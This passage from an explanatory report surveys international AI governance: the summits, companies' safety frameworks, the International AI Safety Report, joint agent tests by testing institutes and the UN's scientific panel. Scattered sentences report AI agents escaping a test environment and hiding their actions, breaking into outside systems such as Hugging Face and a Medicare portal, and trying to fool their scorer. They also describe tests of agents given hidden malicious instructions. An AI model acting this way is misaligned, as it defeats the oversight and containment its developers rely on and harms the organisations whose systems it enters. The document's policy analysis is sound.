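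The promises were much weaker than the warning. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response and meet again in 2024. Each country could choose rules that suited its circumstances. The signatories said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and reduced dangerous capabilities. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

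China did not take part in the second day's more practical agreement to work together on testing new models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this "twin tracks", with a large group that included China and a smaller one built around US allies. It describes China's participation in the summit series as high-level and productive.

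The two-track arrangement partly answered Truss's objection, because China signed a statement of principle but had no part in the testing agreement. The testing agreement started poorly. By late April 2024, three of four major developers had yet to give Britain's institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

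### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit. On May 21, leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing agreement at Bletchley adopted the Seoul Declaration. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reproduces it with the other government texts. The signatories treated innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, so the agenda had already begun to widen. In an annex, they supported closer cooperation between testing institutes, which later formed an international network.

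Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate, more detailed statement the next day. China attended their session but did not sign, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) notes. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, were also missing from the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

The ministers' statement contains the most specific language on severe risk in any of the four summits' government texts. It covers two dangers:

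- a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons;
- a model able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate countermeasures. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Such thresholds would have given governments a common standard for deciding when a model needed special treatment. The Paris statement, issued nine months later, contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

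### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

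Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, shows how such a framework should work:

1. The company assesses a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples.
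3. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below each threshold, including protection for unreleased model weights.
4. It decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it will not develop or release the model at all.

The companies agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. They also promised to explain publicly how they were carrying out the commitments, except where the information was dangerous or commercially sensitive. But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge its own models against them, and could later change its approach if it gave reasons.

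The commitments went further than the White House promises of 2023, which included testing but no point at which a company would stop. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, they were modelled on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Those three companies therefore had less new work to do for the Paris deadline than the rest.

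### Did they publish by Paris?

Most companies did not fully keep the promise on time. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, tracked all 16 companies up to February 10, 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, says the tracker rated six companies as fully compliant, four as partially compliant and six as falling short.

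Even companies that fully complied did not earn high grades. Anthropic received the best mark, a B-minus, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project considered every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, but credited several companies with addressing biological weapons, hacking and deceptive behavior by models.

By December 2025, four more companies had joined the commitments, bringing the total to 20, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to that month's version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Ten of those 12 were original signatories, and the other two were Magic, an American start-up, and the chip company Nvidia.

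The remaining eight were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that IBM summarized its existing governance practices and Samsung issued a framework for on-device AI, but it does not count either as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published one.

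Some of the published frameworks lacked elements the companies had promised in Seoul. METR's comparison found capability thresholds in nine of the 12, conditions for halting a release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The six include most of the companies with the strongest models.

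Companies' frameworks gave uneven attention to the ministers' second danger, a model that evades human oversight. According to METR, Google DeepMind's framework covered misalignment, and Naver's and xAI's covered loss of control. Magic and Microsoft addressed related dangers, such as models that copy themselves or act with a high degree of autonomy. The main categories in OpenAI's framework were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hid what they were doing.

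In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organization SaferAI scored each of the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They concluded that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to establish afterward whether it had kept its word. By that standard, companies that publish a framework have met only the easiest part of the Seoul promise.

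The frameworks influenced later rules despite the signatories' uneven record. A company that ignored its Seoul promise lost some reputation at most, but California now requires the frameworks by law. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for developers of the riskiest models to define measurable levels of risk.

### Paris, February 2025

French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted the third summit on February 10 and 11. France named it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its meeting an AI Safety Summit. France organized the preparations around five subjects: AI for the public good, work, culture, trust and safety, and international governance.

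The statement is mostly about who benefits from AI. The signatories wanted wider access to the technology, a market less concentrated in a few firms, and AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet". France, Germany, India, Kenya, Chile and others launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The summit was the first in the series to discuss AI's energy use, and participants agreed to study AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories. They supported plans for a UN dialogue on AI and a UN scientific panel. As at earlier summits, the text applies only to civil uses of AI (Digital Watch, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

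In one short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praised the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' commitments and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the missing thresholds.

The official list of Paris signatories from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) contains 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, though it had not joined the Seoul texts. The United States and Britain had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Paris. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also signed at Bletchley and are missing from the Paris list.

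The American government gave no formal reasons for not signing the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette, but Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit gives a good idea of them. He said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. Safety was probably not the main objection, though, because the statement contained very little about it. The statement's support for international governance, sustainability and limits on market concentration conflicted with the administration's policies at least as much.

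Britain gave a nearly opposite explanation. In *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*, Twycross (2025), a minister, told a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the statement. She said Britain had refused to sign because the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

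Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the statement, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The official explanation accurately describes the text, which says almost nothing about national security. It also fits the government's decision that month to rename its testing body the AI Security Institute. It became less convincing a year later, when Britain signed a New Delhi declaration that is no clearer about global governance and not much more specific about security.

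### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes five days of meetings that brought heads of state and the chief executives of large technology companies to New Delhi. India organized the agenda around seven "chakras", or pillars: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources and economic growth.

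The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, perhaps because some endorsements arrived late. The United States and Britain signed this time, as did China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

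Governments this far apart could agree on the declaration because it commits them to nothing difficult. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories "take note" of a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, and a set of principles for retraining workers. The closest thing to a safety project is the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use.

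The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Instead, the signatories recognized the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable technical solutions and policies. This may help explain why the United States signed. The declaration relies on industry, omits the UN bodies that the Paris signatories had supported and leaves each government free to do as it likes.

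The following table sets the passages on the gravest risks side by side.

| Summit | Signatories | Wording on the gravest risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU; not China | "severe risks", including models that "evade human oversight" |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or Britain | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
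| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US and China | "potential security aspects" |

Bletchley remains the only summit at which the United States and China signed the same warning of severe harm. Governments agreed on the mild wording of the New Delhi text less than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

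### The Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe treaty

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, began its own talks on AI rules, the Hiroshima AI Process, in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. On October 30, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, G7 leaders published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI.

The Hiroshima code lists 11 voluntary actions for developers, including testing systems before and after release, watching for misuse, publishing reports on capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights from theft. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not call for companies to set in advance the level of risk at which they would stop.

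The advantage of the G7's code of conduct for AI developers is that it comes with a regular way of comparing companies. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting system in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code. No inspector verifies the answers. Japan also created a Friends Group through which countries outside the G7 can support the process. The leaders in Seoul promised to help put the code into practice, so the summits and the G7 process reinforced each other to some extent.

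The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced a treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law binds only the countries that ratify it. Non-members including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel helped to negotiate it, but China did not. It opened for signature on September 5, 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

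States that ratify the treaty must make sure that public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They must also provide for risk assessments and for remedies when AI violates someone's rights. For private companies, each state may either apply the treaty's duties directly or pursue the same aims by other means. The negotiators included this choice largely to keep the United States' support, and critics saw it as a serious loophole. States also don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security.

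The treaty excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception is more useful for the incidents of 2026 than the testing exclusion in the American AI Kill Switch Act. An agent that leaves a test and reaches a hospital's patient records could plausibly fall under the treaty. An agent that copies a company's internal datasets might not, because the treaty protects rights and contains little on computer security. Either victim would depend on national law, since the treaty creates no inspectors or fines.

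### Did the wider agenda weaken safety?

Before the Paris meeting, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warned that the series had to keep its place among a growing number of AI forums. The analysis credits the early summits with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety, the company commitments, an international scientific report and the spread of national testing institutes. It therefore recommends keeping the governance of advanced AI as the main subject, or at least reserving a core track for it. By that standard, Paris and New Delhi diluted the one thing the summits did better than other forums. Many other bodies discuss digital access and skills, but few had brought the United States, China and the leading developers together to discuss loss of control.

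The opposite reading is that a summit devoted to frontier safety would let a few rich states set the agenda and ask the rest to endorse it. The 16 companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments came from six countries, and more than half were American. Most of the 87 countries in New Delhi have no frontier developer to supervise. Their governments are more concerned with whether their citizens can afford AI, whether it works in their languages and how it will affect employment. According to The Week, India widened the focus from frontier risks to economic growth and social inclusion.

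This is a good reason to include development, but it does little to justify leaving out severe risk. Frontier companies' models can harm countries that have no such companies, as happened when an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. Poorer countries may be more exposed because they have fewer specialists to detect an intrusion and less influence over the developer. They would benefit from common thresholds and incident reports at least as much as the United States would.

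The Seoul statement also shows that one text can address both aims. Its ministers covered safety, innovation and inclusivity, with promises on education, small businesses and the participation of developing countries, and they still wrote the most detailed passages on severe risk in the summit series. A wider agenda therefore cannot fully explain what happened afterward. Politics also changed, especially in Washington, where a new president who wanted no international limits on AI had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit.

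Subjects were easy to drop from the summit series because each host chooses the theme and nobody has to report on the previous summit's promises. When the ministers' plan for risk thresholds produced nothing by February 2025, no one had to explain why. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* favors enough structure to keep the summits effective and enough flexibility to keep up with the technology. A short public account of unfinished promises at the start of each meeting would fit that approach and take little effort.

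### The next summit

Switzerland has offered to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The New Delhi declaration names no date or host for a next summit and sets no tasks for it, but the signatories at Bletchley and Seoul had agreed when or where to meet again.

Geneva would be the first summit in the series since companies admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The hosts could revive the Seoul plan for thresholds by building on the versions that several companies and the EU's Code of Practice now have. Britain has meanwhile turned to the G20 with its Manchester Compact, whose aims are much closer to those of the Seoul statement than to those of the declaration Britain signed in New Delhi.

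## The International AI Safety Report and the network of testing institutes

The summits produced two technical projects that have outlasted most of the promises made there. The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The leaders who met in Seoul supported cooperation between testing institutes, which then formed an international network. The report's writers and the network's members have no power over companies or governments. The United States stopped backing the report in 2026 but still belongs to the network.

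### Who writes the report

The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio has chaired the project from the start. More than 30 people wrote the second edition under his leadership (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The writers work mainly at universities, research institutes and non-profits, and none lists an AI developer as an employer.

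Governments nominate advisers to the report but don't choose its writers. The Expert Advisory Panel has nominees from 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Ukraine, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The panel gives technical feedback on a full draft, as do senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government or company has a veto. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the main summary line by line. This makes its conclusions harder for them to disown, but it is slow and lets a few governments press for weaker wording.

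The International AI Safety Report describes competing views where experts disagree. For example, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others expect employment and wages to fall considerably. The report also gives four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. This approach allows Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many such claims, to advise on the same document. It also means readers often cannot tell how many experts hold each view.

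The report makes no policy recommendations because its mandate is to supply evidence for other people's decisions. Another reason is probably that China, India and the EU regulate AI so differently that their nominees could hardly have agreed on what law to recommend.

### From the interim report to the second edition

Bengio's team published an interim report on May 17, 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and the first full report on January 29, 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Shortly before the full report was published, but after the writers had finished, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on difficult reasoning tests, so Bengio added a note about the results. To keep up with such changes, the team issued short updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November.

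The second edition came out on February 3, 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel. The first edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The summits, by contrast, had broadened their scope.

Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the 2025 report, declined to back this one, and it is not on the published list of nominating countries. American researchers and companies still took part. Academics from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. Since backing the report never meant endorsing its findings, the main loss was technical advice from the government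 of the country where most leading developers are based.

### What the 2026 report found

By late 2025, leading systems could answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal level. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier. Yet the best systems still failed at tasks that seem simple, such as counting the objects in a picture. Much of the improvement came from refining models after their initial training and letting them compute for longer before answering.

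The evidence was strongest for harm that had already occurred, such as scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

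Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. They also warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous ability before releasing a model.

Safeguards had improved, but users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The International AI Safety Report favored several layers of protection, so that one can stop what another misses. It expected some incidents to happen anyway, so it also discussed how society could prepare, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure.

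### What later events overtook

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed the British institute's simulated 20-hour attack. It succeeded in a minority of attempts, whereas the report's half-hour figure is for tasks that agents complete reliably, but this difference in reliability alone is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference in task length.

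The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face breach did not meet that definition, because OpenAI was able to quarantine the model afterward, but it made the report's conclusion about loss of control less reassuring. The agents' attempt to fool their scorer confirmed the report's warning about loopholes.

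The report also places cyberattacks under malicious use, which does not fit an attack that no human ordered. It describes most risk management as voluntary, which is still largely correct, but the European Commission has since gained the power to fine developers.

### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. Its founding members were institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, together with the European Commission. China was not a member. The founders described themselves as technical organizations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

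Testing was a natural subject for cooperation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that evaluations give decision-makers a shared language, which makes agreements easier to reach. But the network depended on national governments whose priorities could change. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024), published a week after the launch, described the first real signs of collaboration but also reported concern about the future of the American institute.

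After talks in San Diego in late 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and reports that Britain became the network's coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, pointed out the removal of "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. The new name fits the network's work, because its joint tests had been about methods from the beginning. It probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

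The network's members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside organizations that test AI models, and covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and record what happened during a test. The French institute separately advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

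### A joint test of AI agents

The network has published three joint tests. In the pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes practiced testing one model together. In early 2025, members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Models sometimes gave a warning and then provided the harmful information anyway.

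The largest test, in mid-2025, covered AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on hacking. The United States did not take part, although the testers used its institute's version of one hacking benchmark.

For the fraud and leakage part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tasks were of three kinds:

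- a harmful request, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent should refuse;
- a harmless request that leads the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, which it should ignore;
- a harmless request with an unnoticed danger, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contains a password.

Singapore ran two unnamed models, a larger closed one and a smaller open one, as agents. The agents used simulated tools, so a mistake could not harm anyone outside the test. Two other models graded each agent's actions, and then human reviewers graded them too. France repeated the exercise with a different model and a rewritten grading prompt. South Korea varied model size and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

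The larger model behaved acceptably in 46 percent of tasks on average, and the smaller one in 23 percent. In the earlier language test, where models only had to answer questions, two other models averaged 85 and 74 percent. The tasks also differed, but the gap suggests that safeguards that work in conversation may fail when a model can act.

These percentages measure competence as well as safety. An agent could fail a harmless task because it refused without reason or could not use a tool. Lower competence could also raise a score. The smaller model did better on leakage tasks in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team thought this was because it was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

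The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a result near 50 percent by about eight points in either direction, so most of the smaller differences between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

The two model graders were not reliable enough to replace human reviewers. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the reviewers in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent, usually because the model graded more leniently. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

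For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 tasks from two benchmarks. They began with the same settings, allowing ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Higher temperatures made one model less successful but hardly affected the other. Raising the limit on how much text the models could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (units of text about the size of a short word) produced almost no additional successes.

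Some failures had more to do with the test environment than with hacking ability. On one benchmark, 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's showed signs of a fault in the environment, such as a missing file. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made both models look weaker than they were. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend checking the environment and trying different settings on a few tasks before running a full test.

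Simulated tools made the fraud and leakage test safe but less realistic. Some agents noticed the simulation, and one created a false identity while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. The break-ins during hacking tests in 2026 show the danger of testing agents with real tools.

The division of work within the network has also drawn criticism. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the lead institutes ran the models in all three tests. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the tests. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead part of the work.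 Otherwise, a government may help design a test but be unable to repeat it when it doubts the result.

### The Singapore Consensus

The network excludes China, but Singapore brought Chinese and American scientists together on April 26, 2025, at a meeting of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. They drew up Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The contributors included Max Tegmark of MIT and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, as well as Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

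The Singapore Consensus builds on Bengio's report, which summarizes what researchers know, and sets out what they should study next. It sorts the research problems into three groups: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems after release.

Rivals can cooperate on much of this research because each benefits if the other's systems are safer. A better way to detect whether a model is deceiving its operators, for example, gives a competitor little commercial or military advantage. Cooperation is harder when the research could be dangerous, such as work on detailed methods for getting past safeguards. The agenda also leaves funding to others, so agreement on priorities does not guarantee that anyone will do the work.

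A second meeting led to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its risk assessment section covers loss of control and secure testing facilities, both central to that month's Hugging Face breach. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), the new edition pays more attention to society's ability to withstand AI incidents, and a companion report addresses managing the risks of autonomous agents.

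### Shared science without shared rules

This work has not led governments to adopt common rules. They have no agreed threshold for when a model counts as dangerous and no common duty to report incidents.

The scientific projects were never meant to write rules, and keeping them separate from rule-making has advantages. Chinese and Indian nominees can advise on a report that makes no policy recommendations, and institutes can compare test methods while their ministers disagree about regulation. Governments, not the scientific projects, let the Seoul plan for common risk thresholds lapse.

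The joint tests also show why such thresholds would be difficult to write without shared methods. Governments might, for example, agree on special rules for any model that can carry out a complete attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, would qualify if one success were enough, but not if the rule required success at least half the time. Such mixed results are common. In the network's hacking test, one model solved 57 percent of the tasks on one benchmark in some attempts but failed those same tasks in others. A usable rule would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, which is the kind of detail the network's guidance addresses.

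The defense is weaker on timing. Each edition of the report goes out of date quickly, and the three joint tests mainly taught the institutes how to test. Adan and colleagues found no exercise by the whole network after mid-2025, although Singapore and South Korea have since tested together whether AI agents leak data. To help governments decide about a new model, the institutes would need early access to it and permission to share the results. Britain's difficulties in September 2026 showed that even the network's coordinator could not count on early access.

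Some of the science reaches regulators, for example through the EU's scientific panel, which includes Bengio. No comparable link exists globally, though the United Nations has tried to create one by pairing its own scientific panel with a regular meeting of governments.

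## The United Nations

The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, so nearly every country that a frontier model could harm has a seat there. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on subjects like AI are not legally binding. The Security Council can impose legal duties on all states, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a decision. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models, so the two governments with the most influence over developers can each block binding action by the Council.

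By December 2026 the Assembly had created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, and the Council had debated the subject several times. Neither had adopted a rule that an AI developer must obey.

### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 and gave it a year. Its 39 members included technology executives, government officials and academics from countries such as the United States, Russia and Japan, according to the Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, said they spent most of that year looking for gaps in the international discussion of AI and concluded that the discussion needed a sounder scientific basis.

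In September 2024 the advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had not taken part in any influential international process on AI governance.

The Assembly had meanwhile passed two resolutions on civilian AI. On March 21, 2024, it adopted an American text in favor of safe and trustworthy AI that respects human rights and supports development. On July 1 it adopted a Chinese text on helping poorer countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Both passed without a vote, and the United States and China supported each other's proposals. The United States stopped supporting UN work on AI after its change of president.

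All member states committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 22, 2024. Diplomats spent several months negotiating the details, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). On August 26, 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. It may add shorter briefs on single subjects, and its co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Dialogue brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together for up to two days a year, alternately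 in Geneva and New York. Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI.

The compromise gave each side something. The European Union had pressed for the panel's scientific independence. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, wanted help building their own AI capacity and a real part in decisions. Its speaker said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up those priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

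### Choosing the panel

Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The selection had three stages:

1. The Secretary-General issued an open call. Governments could nominate people, but he only had to give those nominations "due consideration". Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* puts the number of candidates at more than 2,600.
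2. He chose a list of 40 by expertise, region and gender. It could include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees.
3. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so no state could strike out one name.

Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Unlike the rules for the EU's scientific panel, the resolution does not exclude people who work for AI companies. It also does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, although disclosure alone works best when outsiders can read them.

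The Assembly held a vote in February 2026 at the request of the United States. The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia, China and many developing countries, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

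The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarizes the speeches about the panel. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on procedures for using evidence and settling differences, and to publish them.

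The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have two, so the American government's objection did not keep American scientists off the panel. The panel elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs, because the resolution calls for one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. One of the Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business.

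### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1. According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using data up to May. The first full report is due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sorted its findings into seven domains:

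- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, technical systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

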